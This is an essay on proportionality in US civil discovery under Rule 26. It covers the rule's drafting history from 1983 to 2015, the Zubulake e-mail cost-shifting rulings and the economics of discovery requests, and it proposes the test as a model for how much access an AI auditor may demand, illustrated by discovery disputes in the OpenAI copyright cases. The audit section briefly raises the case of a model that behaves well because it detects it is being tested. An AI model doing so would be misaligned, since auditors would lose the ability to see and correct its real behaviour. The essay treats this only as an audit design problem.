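# Proportionality in US Civil Discovery as a Model for the Scope of AI Audits

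## The discovery rule and the AI audits it might guide

In United States civil procedure, proportionality is the requirement that the evidence one side of a lawsuit demands from the other fit the needs of the case. It limits discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. The requirement is in Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts, and judges have had some written version of it since 1983.

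Much the same problem arises when outsiders audit AI systems. An auditor usually wants to see more than the developer wants to show. Every request burdens someone, and nobody knows what it will turn up until someone has fulfilled it. This raises the question of whether the courts' proportionality test could also be used to decide how much access, testing and documentation an AI auditor may demand.

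### How discovery works

A civil lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant did and what remedy the plaintiff wants. Before trial, the lawyers gather evidence, much of which is in the opponent's files. The federal rules let a party send written questions, called interrogatories (up to 25, unless the court allows more), and question a witness under oath in a deposition, normally for no more than one day of seven hours. A party can also demand documents and data. Under Rule 34, as worded in the US Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2006), a party may "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information, and may enter the other side's property to measure or test things there.

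Most discovery happens without a judge. The requesting party sends its demand to the producing party, the side that holds the evidence, which normally has 30 days to respond. If they cannot agree, either can ask the court to order or forbid production. Meeting a demand can take months, even if writing it took an afternoon, and the producing party ordinarily pays for its own compliance. A court can shift some of the cost to the requesting party, as a federal court in New York did in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003).

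In a 1970 statement reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), the committee of judges, lawyers and professors that drafts the civil rules said discovery is worth allowing because it often supplies evidence the parties could not otherwise get, which makes a trial or settlement fairer. The committee added that it had found no positive evidence that discovery promotes settlement. By 1983 it was more worried about lawyers who used discovery tactically, overwhelming opponents with requests or evasive replies. The remedy is proportionality, which Paul Grimm, a federal judge who worked on the rules, defines in *Are We Insane?* as not making the parties spend far more on discovery than the stakes of the lawsuit warrant.

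### The present text

Rule 26(b)(1) sets two conditions on what a party may obtain, leaving aside privileged material such as a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer. The material must be relevant to some party's claim or defense, and it must be proportional to the needs of the case. The U.S. Code's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* lists six considerations that bear on proportionality:

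1. "The importance of the issues at stake in the action." A case about free speech may justify more discovery than the damages alone would suggest.
2. "The amount in controversy." A search that costs $200,000 looks very different in a $50,000 dispute and in a $50 million one.
3. "The parties' relative access to relevant information." Sometimes one side holds nearly all the evidence, and that side will then usually carry more of the work.
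4. "The parties' resources." What each side can afford matters, but wealth does not justify unlimited requests and poverty does not excuse a party from every request.
5. "The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues." A demand can concern a grave matter and still do little to settle it, for instance because the documents cover the wrong years.
6. "Whether the burden or expense of the proposed discovery outweighs its likely benefit." Burden takes in money, staff time, delay and the exposure of secrets. Likely benefit is the value one can expect from the demand before anyone has seen what it will produce.

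The rule contains no weights and no formula. A judge considers all six and reaches a decision for the particular case.

Rule 26(b)(2)(C) separately requires the judge to limit discovery, whether or not a party asks, if it is unreasonably duplicative or if the same information is available from a source that is more convenient, less burdensome or less expensive. The judge must also limit discovery if the requesting party has already had ample opportunity to get the information in the case, or if the request falls outside the scope defined in (b)(1).

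The two provisions are easy to mix up because the burden-benefit factors were in (b)(2)(C)(iii) until December 1, 2015, and earlier opinions and articles cite them there. The factors are now in (b)(1), and (b)(2)(C)(iii) merely refers back to it. The distinction has some practical importance for anyone borrowing from the rule, because what remains in (b)(2)(C) is mostly about waste and applies however high the stakes are. If an auditor could answer a question just as well with ordinary queries to a model, a similar rule would bar a more intrusive method even if the question were extremely important.

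### How the wording got there

*Rule 26*, a reference page from the electronic-discovery organization EDRM, lists thirteen sets of amendments to the rule that took effect between 1948 and 2015. Only a few concern proportionality. Judges had been limiting excessive demands without a written test. *A Practical Guide to Achieving Proportionality* (Laporte and Redgrave, 2015) cites a 1940 ruling that a second deposition of the plaintiff was unnecessary because other discovery was available.

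The Supreme Court of the United States (1983) put the first written test of proportionality into the rules with amendments that took effect on August 1 of that year. Courts had to limit discovery that was "unduly burdensome or expensive", given the amount of money in dispute, the importance of the issues, the needs of the case and the parties' resources. The amendments also deleted a sentence that let parties use the discovery tools as often as they liked unless a court ordered otherwise. They added Rule 26(g), under which a lawyer who signs a discovery request or objection certifies that it is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. In its note, the committee complained that district judges had been reluctant to limit discovery, and it encouraged them to be more aggressive.

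The 1983 text does not mention benefit. The 1993 amendments added the comparison between burden and likely benefit, together with the factor on how important the discovery is in resolving the issues. Even Laporte and Redgrave, who reproduce the 1983 wording correctly in their history, attribute the later wording to 1983 in their introduction. The slip is small, but it makes the cost-benefit element look ten years older than it is, as if it had been part of the original test.

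The 1993 drafters also split the old paragraph in two and put the factors in a new paragraph headed as limitations. They wanted to give courts tighter control, since what they called the information explosion had raised the cost of wide-ranging discovery. The change had little effect. Laporte and Redgrave searched a database of federal cases and found only 120 between 1993 and 2006 that cited the provision under its new number, though the true figure must be higher because many discovery rulings never reach a database. In 2000 the committee tried again with a sentence reminding readers that the limits applied to all discovery, and conceded in its note that the sentence was "otherwise redundant".

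In 2006 the limits became (b)(2)(C), and a new (b)(2)(B) dealt with electronic information that is hard to reach. A party need not search a source that it shows to be "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost", unless the other side shows good cause. The committee recognized that the court and the parties may know too little about what an unsearched source contains to judge what searching it is worth, so it suggested sampling the source first.

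The 2015 amendments grew out of a 2010 conference at Duke University. Campbell (2014), who chaired the drafting committee, summarized the surveys behind them in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, and the results were mixed. When the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, asked lawyers in 3,550 recently closed cases, more than half thought the cost of discovery had been about right for their clients' stakes, and a quarter thought it too high. In a survey of fellows of the American College of Trial Lawyers, almost half believed that discovery is abused in almost every case. The results may differ partly because a lawyer asked about one finished case has an actual bill to think of, while a lawyer asked about the system may be thinking of the worst case they remember. The case for reform was probably strongest for small disputes, where more than 80 percent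 of respondents in two other surveys, one of them made up mainly of plaintiffs' lawyers, called the costs disproportionate.

The committee also first proposed lowering the presumptive caps on depositions from ten to five and on interrogatories from 25 to 15. The proposal met what Campbell calls "fierce resistance" because many lawyers feared that the presumptive caps would become fixed and keep them from getting evidence they needed. The committee withdrew the proposal and relied on the case-by-case test. It moved the factors back into (b)(1), added relative access to information, and put the importance of the issues ahead of the amount in controversy.

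The move was also controversial, and the package drew more than 2,300 written comments. Critics predicted that "not proportional" would become a blanket objection and that requesting parties would have to justify every demand. The committee denied both in its final note, which appears in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. It wrote that the change left existing responsibilities as they were and that boilerplate objections remained improper. Some judges read the change differently. *Proportionality Today* (2016) cites a federal court in Washington State as saying that the amendments had "dramatically changed" what is discoverable, and one in New Mexico as saying that they encouraged judges to favor a narrower scope.

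The test has not changed since then. *Early Privilege Protocols* (Cole, 2026) explains that the December 2025 amendments concern privilege and the parties' first planning conference. The *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026) describes one further change to Rule 26 that awaits approval, which would only require parties to disclose whether they expect each witness to testify in person or remotely.

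### Stakes that money does not measure

The drafting history weighs against treating the whole proportionality rule as a cost-benefit test. The sixth factor does read like one, allowing a demand if its likely benefit exceeds its burden or expense.

The rule has included the importance of the issues from the start, to account for what a damages figure leaves out. The 1983 committee wrote that courts should measure significance in "philosophic, social, or institutional terms", and gave employment practices and free speech as examples of fields where a case may matter far beyond the money involved. In 2015 the committee repeated the passage and added that many suits seek little or no money but still seek to vindicate "vitally important personal or public values". Campbell reports that the committee reversed the order of the opening factors to avoid implying that the amount in controversy matters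 most.

The grammar of the rule also changed. Between 1993 and 2015, the court had to decide whether burden outweighed benefit, taking the other factors into account. Under the present text, the court decides whether the discovery is proportional to the needs of the case, and the comparison of burden with benefit is the last of six considerations. One could still fold everything into that comparison by defining "benefit" broadly enough, but this reading would make the other five largely redundant, and it is hard to reconcile with the care the committee took over their order.

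The rule gives no method for weighing a constitutional right against the cost of document review. Critics of the 2015 change argued, with some justification, that the factors were subjective and too flexible for courts to apply uniformly. This flexibility is tolerable in court partly because a judge hears both sides, knows the case and has to decide. It could be much less tolerable in a process without a judge.

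### What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or its developer by someone outside the team that built it. The auditor may be an accounting or consulting firm, a specialist testing company, a government body, a university group, or a separate department of the developer. The developer often commissions the audit, chooses the auditor and pays. A customer may ask for an audit before buying, or an investor before investing, and a regulator may demand one under a statute that requires audits. Researchers or journalists sometimes audit a public system without a commission or permission, using the same access as ordinary users.

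An auditor's requests can range from trivial to very intrusive. The least intrusive is for black-box access, which lets the auditor only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). An auditor may also request the training data, logs of how people have used the system, the developer's own test results and incident reports, and interviews with the staff who made the decisions. The scope of an audit also includes the period under examination, the budget for testing and the right to publish.

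How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the auditor wants to know whether it ranks women lower. Testing it on several thousand applications matched on everything but sex may largely answer that, and requires only black-box access. If the concern is instead that a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, more queries of the same kind may not settle the question, because the model might detect those too. The auditor then has a better case for seeing internals and training records. The fifth factor in Rule 26(b)(1) concerns how important the evidence is to resolving the point in dispute.

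Developers have several reasons to resist audits, some better than others. Answering an auditor's questions takes engineers away from other work, large test runs use expensive computing hardware, and an audit before release can delay a product. Wider access also raises the risk that someone steals the model's weights or learns trade secrets, and logs contain users' private conversations. These are burdens in the sense of the discovery rule, and courts can reduce some of them. Under Rule 26(c), for example, a judge can order that a party reveal a trade secret only in a specified way. A developer may also fear that a critical report will embarrass it or supply evidence for a future plaintiff. That fear is understandable, but it grows with the seriousness of the auditor's findings, so counting it in full as a burden would protect the developers with the most to hide.

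AI audits resemble discovery in some respects. The auditor is like a requesting party and the developer like a producing party, and the developer holds nearly all the relevant information. The committee had this kind of imbalance in mind when it added relative access to its list of proportionality factors. It wrote that when one party has vast amounts of information and the other has very little, the burden of responding falls more heavily on the party that has more, "and properly so".

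The discovery rule limits discovery to what is relevant to the claims and defenses in the case, which makes it a poor fit for many audits. In 2000 the committee wrote that parties have "no entitlement to discovery to develop new claims or defenses" beyond those in their pleadings, and Laporte and Redgrave quote a 1966 appeals court ruling that a plaintiff may not go on indefinitely looking for evidence to support a mere "hunch". Yet the whole purpose of an audit is often to look for problems that nobody has alleged. An audit that doesn't start from a complaint needs some other stated purpose against which to judge whether its scope is proportional.

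### A model, with no legal force over auditors

Rule 26 governs discovery in civil cases in the federal trial courts, including lawsuits against AI developers. It is not a precedent for AI audits in the legal sense of a past decision that a court must follow. Outside a lawsuit, an auditor whom a developer has turned away cannot invoke it. The auditor's access then depends on a contract, a statute if one applies, or the developer's goodwill.

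The rule can still serve as a model because it reflects more than forty years of drafting and argument about how to limit demands for information when the requester doesn't know what exists and the respondent would rather not disclose it. But audit designers don't have to follow the rule, so each part they borrow needs its own justification. The six factors, the way of estimating burden and benefit, and the use of a judge to apply them were all developed for lawsuits, and perhaps only some of them work outside litigation.

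## How courts decide whether a discovery request is proportionate

A dispute over proportionality usually begins when the producing party answers a written demand by handing over some of the material and objecting to the rest. The lawyers then negotiate, typically over whose files to search, for which dates and with which search terms. If that fails, the requesting party can ask the court to compel production, or the producing party can ask for a protective order, which forbids discovery or sets conditions on it. Rule 26(c), as reproduced by EDRM, requires a party seeking a protective order to certify that it first tried in good faith to resolve the dispute without the court. The judge can grant the demand, refuse it, narrow it, postpone part of it or make the requesting party pay.

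### What each side must show

Rule 26(b)(1) does not place a burden of proof on either party, as the federal magistrate judge Craig Shaffer (2015) points out in *The "Burdens" of Applying Proportionality*. Other rules do. For example, a party that wants a protective order has to show good cause. In practice, each side has to supply the facts it is best placed to know.

A producing party that claims undue burden has to support the claim with facts about its own files. According to the law firm Finnegan, Kansas courts have accepted evidence of how long compliance would take, how many sources the party would have to contact and how many documents might be responsive. Courts often enforced the request if the party offered no adequate proof. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proportionality in Electronic Discovery* (2017), a guide by a legal research institute, cites a South Carolina case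 in which the court rejected a defendant's objection to the cost. The defendant had submitted no invoice, no statement of work and nothing about its own finances. *Proportionality Today* cites a similar ruling against the truck maker Daimler, from the month the 2015 amendments took effect.

Courts insist that a party objecting to the burden of a request give specifics, because only that party can see its systems and it benefits from exaggerating the work involved. Specifics also give the requesting party something to negotiate over, which a bare statement that the request is "unduly burdensome" does not. For example, if the objection is that a search would cover forty employees, the requesting party can offer to start with five.

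A court may reject a producing party's complaint about a burden that the party created itself. The Sedona Conference contrasts two rulings about old data on backup tapes. In one, a hospital company had relied on disaster-recovery tapes to preserve evidence, and the court rejected its complaint that the tapes were expensive to search. In the other, UPS had a valid business reason for storing data that way, and the court did not order production.

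The requesting party has to say what it expects to learn. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, quote the rule drafters' 2015 note, under which a party that calls a request important should be able to explain how the information "bears on the issues as that party understands them". Without that explanation, the judge has nothing to weigh against the cost of the request. The requesting party does not have to prove that the evidence exists and can point to indirect signs instead. The Sedona Conference lists several, such as whether central figures in the dispute wrote the documents, whether they wrote them at the time of the key events and whether earlier production suggests that there is more to find. Gelbach and Kobayashi add that a producing party that calls a request unimportant should often have to explain why, since it may know far better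 than its opponent what the files contain.

### *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*

The best-known worked example is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003), a dispute over e-mail at the bank UBS. In August 2001, Laura Zubulake, who sold Asian equities there, filed a charge of sex discrimination with the federal agency that handles such complaints. UBS fired her in October, and she sued in February 2002.

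In June 2002 Zubulake asked UBS for all documents concerning communications among its employees about her. UBS produced about 350 pages, of which roughly 100 were e-mails, and objected to much of the rest. After angry letters and a conference with a magistrate judge, UBS agreed in September to produce e-mails from five named employees for August 1999 to December 2001, if it could retrieve them. It then produced no more e-mails, and estimated that retrieving them from its backup tapes would cost about $300,000. Zubulake knew the production was incomplete because she had about 450 pages of e-mail herself. In December the magistrate judge ordered UBS to provide a witness who understood its storage. The witness testified that the relevant files were on 94 tapes, each of which took about five days to restore. Zubulake then asked the court to order production at UBS's expense.

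Judge Shira Scheindlin found in May 2003 that the e-mails were plainly relevant and that Zubulake was entitled to them. The producing party normally pays for discovery, and Scheindlin would consider shifting the cost only for data that is hard to access. UBS therefore had to pay to search its live servers and optical disks, which it could query with a few keywords. She would consider cost-shifting for the backup tapes, because UBS had to restore them before it could search them.

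Courts at the time used an eight-factor test from *Rowe Entertainment*, a 2002 case. Every reported decision that applied it had shifted costs to the requesting party. Scheindlin thought this happened partly because courts gave all the factors equal weight and guessed at what the tapes held. Her replacement test has seven factors in rough order of importance. The first two, which she called the marginal utility test, concern how likely the search is to find something relevant and new. The next three concern cost. The sixth, the importance of the issues, rarely matters but can outweigh the others when it does. The seventh, the relative benefit to each party, matters least because the requesting party nearly always gains more.

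To avoid guessing, the judge ordered UBS to restore five tapes that Zubulake would choose, at UBS's own expense, and to report the results and the time and money spent. Zubulake chose the tapes with her supervisor's e-mails from May to September 2001.

In her second cost-shifting opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, issued in July 2003, Scheindlin described what was on the five tapes. They held 8,344 e-mails, or 6,203 without duplicates. A search for Zubulake's name and initials found 1,541, and UBS judged about 600 of these responsive to her request. Her lawyers presented 68 to the court as highly relevant. In one, her supervisor suggested to a colleague how to word a complaint against her, although he had testified that he had not solicited the complaint. He had not saved this e-mail, and it survived only on the tapes. Scheindlin found that the e-mails revealed a hostile relationship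 but contained no direct evidence that the hostility was related to Zubulake's sex.

The sample cost $19,003, of which $11,525 was for restoring and searching the tapes and the rest for lawyers and paralegals. UBS had by now reduced its count of relevant tapes to 77, so 72 remained. At the same cost per tape, restoring and searching them would cost $165,955, and review by lawyers and paralegals would bring the total to $273,649. Scheindlin then went through her factors:

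| Factor | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How closely the request targets relevant information | Limited to five employees and a set period | Against shifting |
| 2. Availability from other sources | Hundreds of e-mails existed only on the tapes | Slightly against |
| 3. Cost compared with the amount in controversy | $165,955 in a case potentially worth millions | Against |
| 4. Cost compared with each party's resources | UBS was vastly richer, though Zubulake could perhaps pay something | Against |
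| 5. Ability and incentive to control costs | UBS chose the vendor, but after that neither side could do much | Neutral |
| 6. Importance of the issues | Discrimination is a weighty issue but a common claim | Neutral |
| 7. Relative benefit to each party | Zubulake stood to gain far more | For shifting |

Scheindlin set Zubulake's share of the cost at 25 percent. She reasoned that it had to be below half, because most of the factors favored Zubulake, and above zero, because the search might still find nothing decisive. The factors did not produce an exact percentage, and she called the allocation a matter of judgment and fairness.

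The 25 percent applied only to restoration and searching, so Zubulake's share came to about $41,500, or 15 percent of the projected total. UBS had to pay for all the legal review because it controlled that cost. It had used a senior associate at $410 an hour for work that a junior or contract lawyer could have done. Scheindlin also noted that the parties could still agree to return any privileged document produced by mistake, which would let UBS skip the privilege review.

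The sample clarified the benefit more than the cost. UBS had already estimated restoration at about $175,000, which was close to the later projection, though the estimate covered more tapes. But before the sample, nobody outside UBS could have known how many unproduced e-mails there were, or that some contradicted sworn testimony.

Scheindlin's presumption that the 68 e-mails were reasonably representative of all 77 tapes is a weak point, because Zubulake chose which tapes to sample and had every reason to choose those most likely to contain useful e-mails. The sample probably gave a fair estimate of the cost per tape but probably overstated how much useful evidence the other tapes would contain.

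The estimates of the stakes were worse. Zubulake said a successful plaintiff could reasonably expect economic damages of between $15.3 million and $19.2 million, and UBS said at most $1.265 million. By 2004, according to K&L Gates' *Zubulake V* (2004), Scheindlin had found that UBS had failed to take all the steps needed to preserve and produce its data. She had also decided to give the jury an adverse inference instruction, which lets jurors assume that the deleted e-mails would have hurt UBS. The jury awarded $29.2 million in April 2005. Dorsey's *Former Senior Trader on International Equities Desk Receives $29.2 Million Jury Verdict* (2005) reports that $9.1 million of this was compensation for past and future pay. That $9.1 million is about seven times UBS's highest figure and well below Zubulake's lowest.

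### Sampling, phasing and protective orders

Scheindlin took the idea of a test run from *McPeek v. Ashcroft*, a 2001 case in which the court had the Justice Department restore one official's e-mails for one year before anyone argued about the rest. The method works best when the sources resemble one another. The Sedona guide advises the parties to consider whether a random or statistical sample would support an extrapolation, and whether the requesting party should see the whole sample or get only a description of the irrelevant part. If the requesting party sees only the relevant documents, it has to trust the other side's account of the rest.

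Judges also use phasing, which means conducting discovery in stages. The first stage covers clearly relevant material from the cheapest sources, and its results help the parties decide what to look for next. In a nationwide fraud case that The Sedona Conference describes, the allegations went back to 2003, but the court began with the defendant's operations in seven states from 2014 onward. The Sedona Conference insists that a party that agrees to phasing should not face a higher hurdle when it later asks for more. Otherwise discovery could easily end after the first phase, and a requesting party would have good reason to refuse phasing. Moss (2009), in *Litigation Discovery*, argues that the debate has focused too much on limiting the amount of discovery and that courts should pay more attention to timing, so that expensive discovery happens only in cases that need it.

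A protective order can make an initial disclosure acceptable to a party that is reluctant to produce information. Under Rule 26(c), the judge can specify the time and place of disclosure and, explicitly since 2015, who pays for it. A judge who is unsure about a large demand can therefore allow a small part of it on strict terms and decide on the rest later.

### The economics of one more request

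Economists would say the judge is looking for the margin, the point at which the value of the next batch of evidence (the marginal benefit) has fallen to the cost of producing it (the marginal cost). If one person bore all the costs of discovery and received all its benefits, they would stop there. Gelbach and Kobayashi do not offer this comparison as a rule for judges, but they use it to explain why parties left to themselves may demand too much. The requesting party pays only to write the demand and read the results, while its opponent pays for the search.

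In their example, a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the expected judgment is $50,000. Extensive discovery would raise the chance to 75 percent and the expected judgment to $75,000. It would cost the plaintiff nothing and the defendant $30,000. The plaintiff will demand it, although it costs $5,000 more than the $25,000 it is worth to her. A judge could refuse the request or make the plaintiff pay for the discovery. In this example, either ruling would prevent the discovery, since she would not spend $30,000 to gain $25,000.

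In theory, the defendant could offer the plaintiff $27,000 to drop the request, and both would be better off. Gelbach (2016), in *Can Simple Mechanism Design Results be Used to Implement the Proportionality Standard in Discovery?*, notes that such bargaining should eliminate wasteful discovery, and uses a simple model to show that a sufficiently informed court could bring about the same result. But Gelbach concludes that real courts have too little information to do this.

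Gelbach and Kobayashi identify another problem with vague requests. The producing party's lawyers decide which documents answer the request, which is in effect work for their opponent, and they have little reason to do it well. If they sort carelessly, the requesting party gets fewer relevant documents and more irrelevant ones to read. A disappointing yield therefore does not prove that the files held little, because the other side may have searched them poorly. An AI developer that selected records for an auditor would also have little reason to do it well.

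Even if a judge knew the exact costs and benefits of discovery, the judge would still have to decide what is fair. Suppose a plaintiff would certainly win $1 million, but only after discovery that costs the defendant $2 million. Refusing the discovery would avoid the $2 million cost, but it would leave a plaintiff with a valid claim unpaid. Gelbach and Kobayashi call this a choice about distribution.

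### Benefits to people outside the case

The benefit considered so far is the plaintiff's gain. For society as a whole, that gain is mostly a transfer, since the defendant pays every extra dollar she receives. Gelbach and Kobayashi mention this in a footnote and set it aside, but a full accounting of the benefits would have to reflect it. Society benefits in other ways, such as through more accurate judgments, better precedents and companies that behave more carefully because they expect to face the evidence in court.

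Gelbach and Kobayashi extend their example to show how large such benefits could be. The defendant is a construction company deciding whether to spend an extra $40,000 to protect passersby, without which one of them will suffer a $100,000 injury. The company is optimistic about lawsuits and expects a suit with limited discovery to cost it $25,000, with $10,000 in expected damages and $15,000 in legal costs. It will not spend $40,000 to save $25,000, so someone gets hurt. If the company instead expects extensive discovery, it expects to lose $60,000, so it pays for the protection. A judge who looked only at the lawsuit would refuse the $30,000 search as wasteful, but the prospect of that search would have led the company to prevent the $100,000 injury.

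The paper admits that its example is highly contrived. The example also relies on discovery as a penalty, since the company takes care mainly because discovery is expensive, and a fine of the same size would work just as well. A better argument for counting benefits outside the lawsuit would rest on what the evidence reveals, which is harder to measure.

Stephen Burbank, writing in *The Review of Litigation* (2015), admires this analysis but worries that judges will neglect its second half. Congress often relies on private lawsuits to enforce its laws, and it encourages them by making losing defendants pay the plaintiff's legal fees or multiplied damages. These suits need discovery, so if courts cut it back, either enforcement weakens or the government has to pay for more of it. But the producing party is in court with a cost estimate, while the people who benefit from enforcement are absent.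 Burbank argues that people naturally favor those who are present and quantities they can measure. He cites a study of cost-benefit analyses by federal agencies in which every analysis put a dollar figure on at least some costs, but only half did so for any benefits. Judges have less time and staff than agencies, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

One could reply that the rule already tells judges to consider the importance of the issues, and that this factor covers the benefits Burbank has in mind. Gelbach and Kobayashi use it to explain why a judge might approve discovery that costs more than the whole amount in controversy. They suggest applying it through break-even analysis, a method they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The judge asks how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to justify the request, and then whether they are likely to be that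 large. In the first example, they would have to be worth $5,000, or $30,000 if the judge treats the plaintiff's gain as a mere transfer. Judges may still have different intuitions about whether the benefits in a given case are large enough.

The reply is correct on paper, but *Zubulake* suggests that the importance factor may have little effect in practice. Employment practices were one of the drafters' own examples, yet Scheindlin treated the factor as neutral, because discrimination claims are common and a factor that counted in all of them would mean almost nothing. She protected such claims in another way. She warned in her May opinion that frequent cost-shifting would cripple discovery in discrimination cases, and she had the producing party pay when the question was close. That default probably helped Zubulake more than the importance factor could have, and it didn't require anyone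 to estimate the social value of her lawsuit.

### Evidence on whether the test works

The best evidence on ordinary litigation is still the 2009 survey of lawyers in closed cases, most of whom thought discovery costs were about right. Lee and Willging (2009), in *Federal Judicial Center National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, report that nearly half of the lawyers they invited responded. The lawyer J. Douglas Richards disputes claims of runaway expense by citing the survey's finding that the median cost of discovery, including attorneys' fees, was only 1.6 percent of what one side had at stake. The survey also asked what share of litigation costs discovery should make up in a typical federal case. The Federal Judicial Center reports that the median answer was 33 percent among plaintiffs' attorneys and 40 percent among defendants' attorneys.

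Surveys of general opinion are more negative. When the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation surveyed lawyers, 82 percent agreed that discovery is too expensive. Their median estimate was that discovery made up 70 percent of litigation costs in cases that did not go to trial, and they thought 50 percent would be right. The *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* asked the 200 largest US companies about their costs, and almost 20 percent answered some or all of it. Its questions on closed cases covered only those that had cost more than $250,000. It can describe expensive cases at large companies but is little evidence of how common they are, and some cases can be ruinous even when the median cost is low.

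These figures can't show whether discovery was proportionate, because they measure its cost but not the value of the evidence. Spending even 1.6 percent of the stakes on useless documents is wasteful, while spending half could be reasonable if the documents decided the case. Burbank makes the same criticism of the empirical literature in general, including the studies whose methods he considers sound.

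Judicial opinions offer some evidence on the effects of the 2015 amendments. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a law review article on the new rules, finds that courts have been liberal in allowing discovery on whether a case can proceed as a class action. It also argues that ineffective lawyering can explain the outcomes of many cases, as it could before the amendments. But if the amendments mainly led lawyers to ask for less or give up sooner, opinions would not show it. A survey could in principle, and Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the questions asked in 2009. However, it received 91 responses, which the institute considered too few to support conclusions.

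### Judging evidence that nobody has seen

The test is circular, and better surveys would not change that. To decide whether a search is worth its cost, the judge has to estimate the value of what it will find, which nobody can know beforehand. In *Rowe* the court treated the likely value of the e-mails as modest because no witness had testified to any incriminating ones. Scheindlin objected that such proof "will rarely exist in advance of obtaining the requested discovery". A federal court in Washington, D.C., likewise observed in *Peskoff v. Faber* (2007) that one can assess the importance of a forensic examination of a computer only after the examination.

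Courts can't rely on the parties to tell them how valuable the evidence is. Gelbach and Kobayashi note that the requesting party will exaggerate its value and the producing party will play it down. Either may also be honestly wrong about how much a document would influence the outcome. Judges generally know no more about the case than the less informed party, and they may know even less in future, because producing parties have good reason to object early, before anyone has learned much about the case. Money already spent is irrelevant to whether the next step is worthwhile, so a party that waits until it has paid for most of the search has little left to save.

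Sampling only partly solves the problem. The judge still has to decide whether the sample is worth paying for, and then has to assume that the rest resembles it. That assumption is fairly safe for costs, because restoring one tape is much like restoring another, but much less safe for evidence, because a single document can decide a case. If a decisive e-mail had been on only one of UBS's 77 tapes, a random sample of five would have missed it about 94 percent of the time. Even after reading the best evidence from the five tapes actually sampled, Scheindlin could say only that the value of searching the rest was "potentially high".

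## How the test has worked in lawsuits over AI and other software

The evidence in *Zubulake* was stored on 77 backup tapes. In a lawsuit over an AI system, the evidence may be a dataset too large for anyone to read, or the private conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with the case. Federal courts have so far applied the existing Rule 26 to such material. The copyright cases against OpenAI in New York are probably the most detailed record of how courts do this.

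### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles, which the lawyers call regurgitation. The publishers, who litigate together as the News Plaintiffs (2026), recount the early disputes in a later motion. The Times's requests in February 2024 included a list of every data sample in the training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection instead. In September it told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently, and proposed that the publishers search them on laptops in a room in San Francisco. Wang asked why it would be more efficient for the publishers to search, but she ordered the arrangement, which became known as the sandbox.

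*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied two virtual machines for the publishers' search, and that in November 2024 the publishers lost all the programs and search results they had stored on one of them. By then they had spent more than 150 hours on the search. The recovered files had lost their names and folder structure, so they could no longer serve as evidence of where OpenAI had used the copied articles. The Times said OpenAI's engineers had erased the data, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox.

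The publishers next asked OpenAI to admit or deny a list of facts about their articles. OpenAI refused to answer the list, which by its count contained nearly 500 million requests. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search its own data for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues point out that this search can miss an article that another site has republished without the original address, or that someone has paraphrased.

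A full listing of the data and 500 million admissions were both unlikely to pass a proportionality test. The final arrangement did better because OpenAI, which knew the system, was asked a narrower question. The sandbox had given the publishers access to the data on machines that OpenAI controlled, but left them to do the work and bear the risk of error. The rule's drafters expected the party with more information to do more of the work, and here that happened only after the sandbox approach had failed.

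### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the model's answers. They could use their own prompts to show that ChatGPT was able to reproduce an article, but they needed the logs to show how often it had done so for ordinary users. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, and the issue reached the court in January 2025, according to *Order* (Wang, 2025). In May Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs, including chats that users had deleted. Judge Sidney Stein, the district judge in the litigation, upheld this order in June. The general duty ended in September, and a narrower one covering accounts linked to certain web domains replaced it.

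By then the parties were arguing over a sample of 20 million consumer conversations. As an alternative, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. In a brief that November, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were unrelated to the claims and objected that the order invaded the privacy of millions of users without any showing that their conversations were relevant. In a second brief in December, OpenAI (2025) made the same objection in the terms of the discovery rule, arguing that the court had given too little weight to the privacy of people who were not parties to the case.

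Wang had already rejected the objection in *Order*, a ruling of barely two pages issued on November 7, 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order already in force and the de-identification of all 20 million conversations failed to protect its users. OpenAI had spent two and a half months on de-identification, which meant removing identifying details from the conversations. Wang told the parties to keep discussing further protections but ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

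The reasoning is weak on de-identification, which works well for names and account numbers but less well for what people say about themselves. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the case, describes a chat in which a user asked for help drafting a police complaint and gave enough personal detail, including children's names, for a reader to identify the user. The chat came from a set of 93,000 that Washington Post reporters had analyzed, and 20 million conversations would contain many more like it. The protective order therefore matters more than the de-identification, because it restricts what the publishers' side may do with what it learns.

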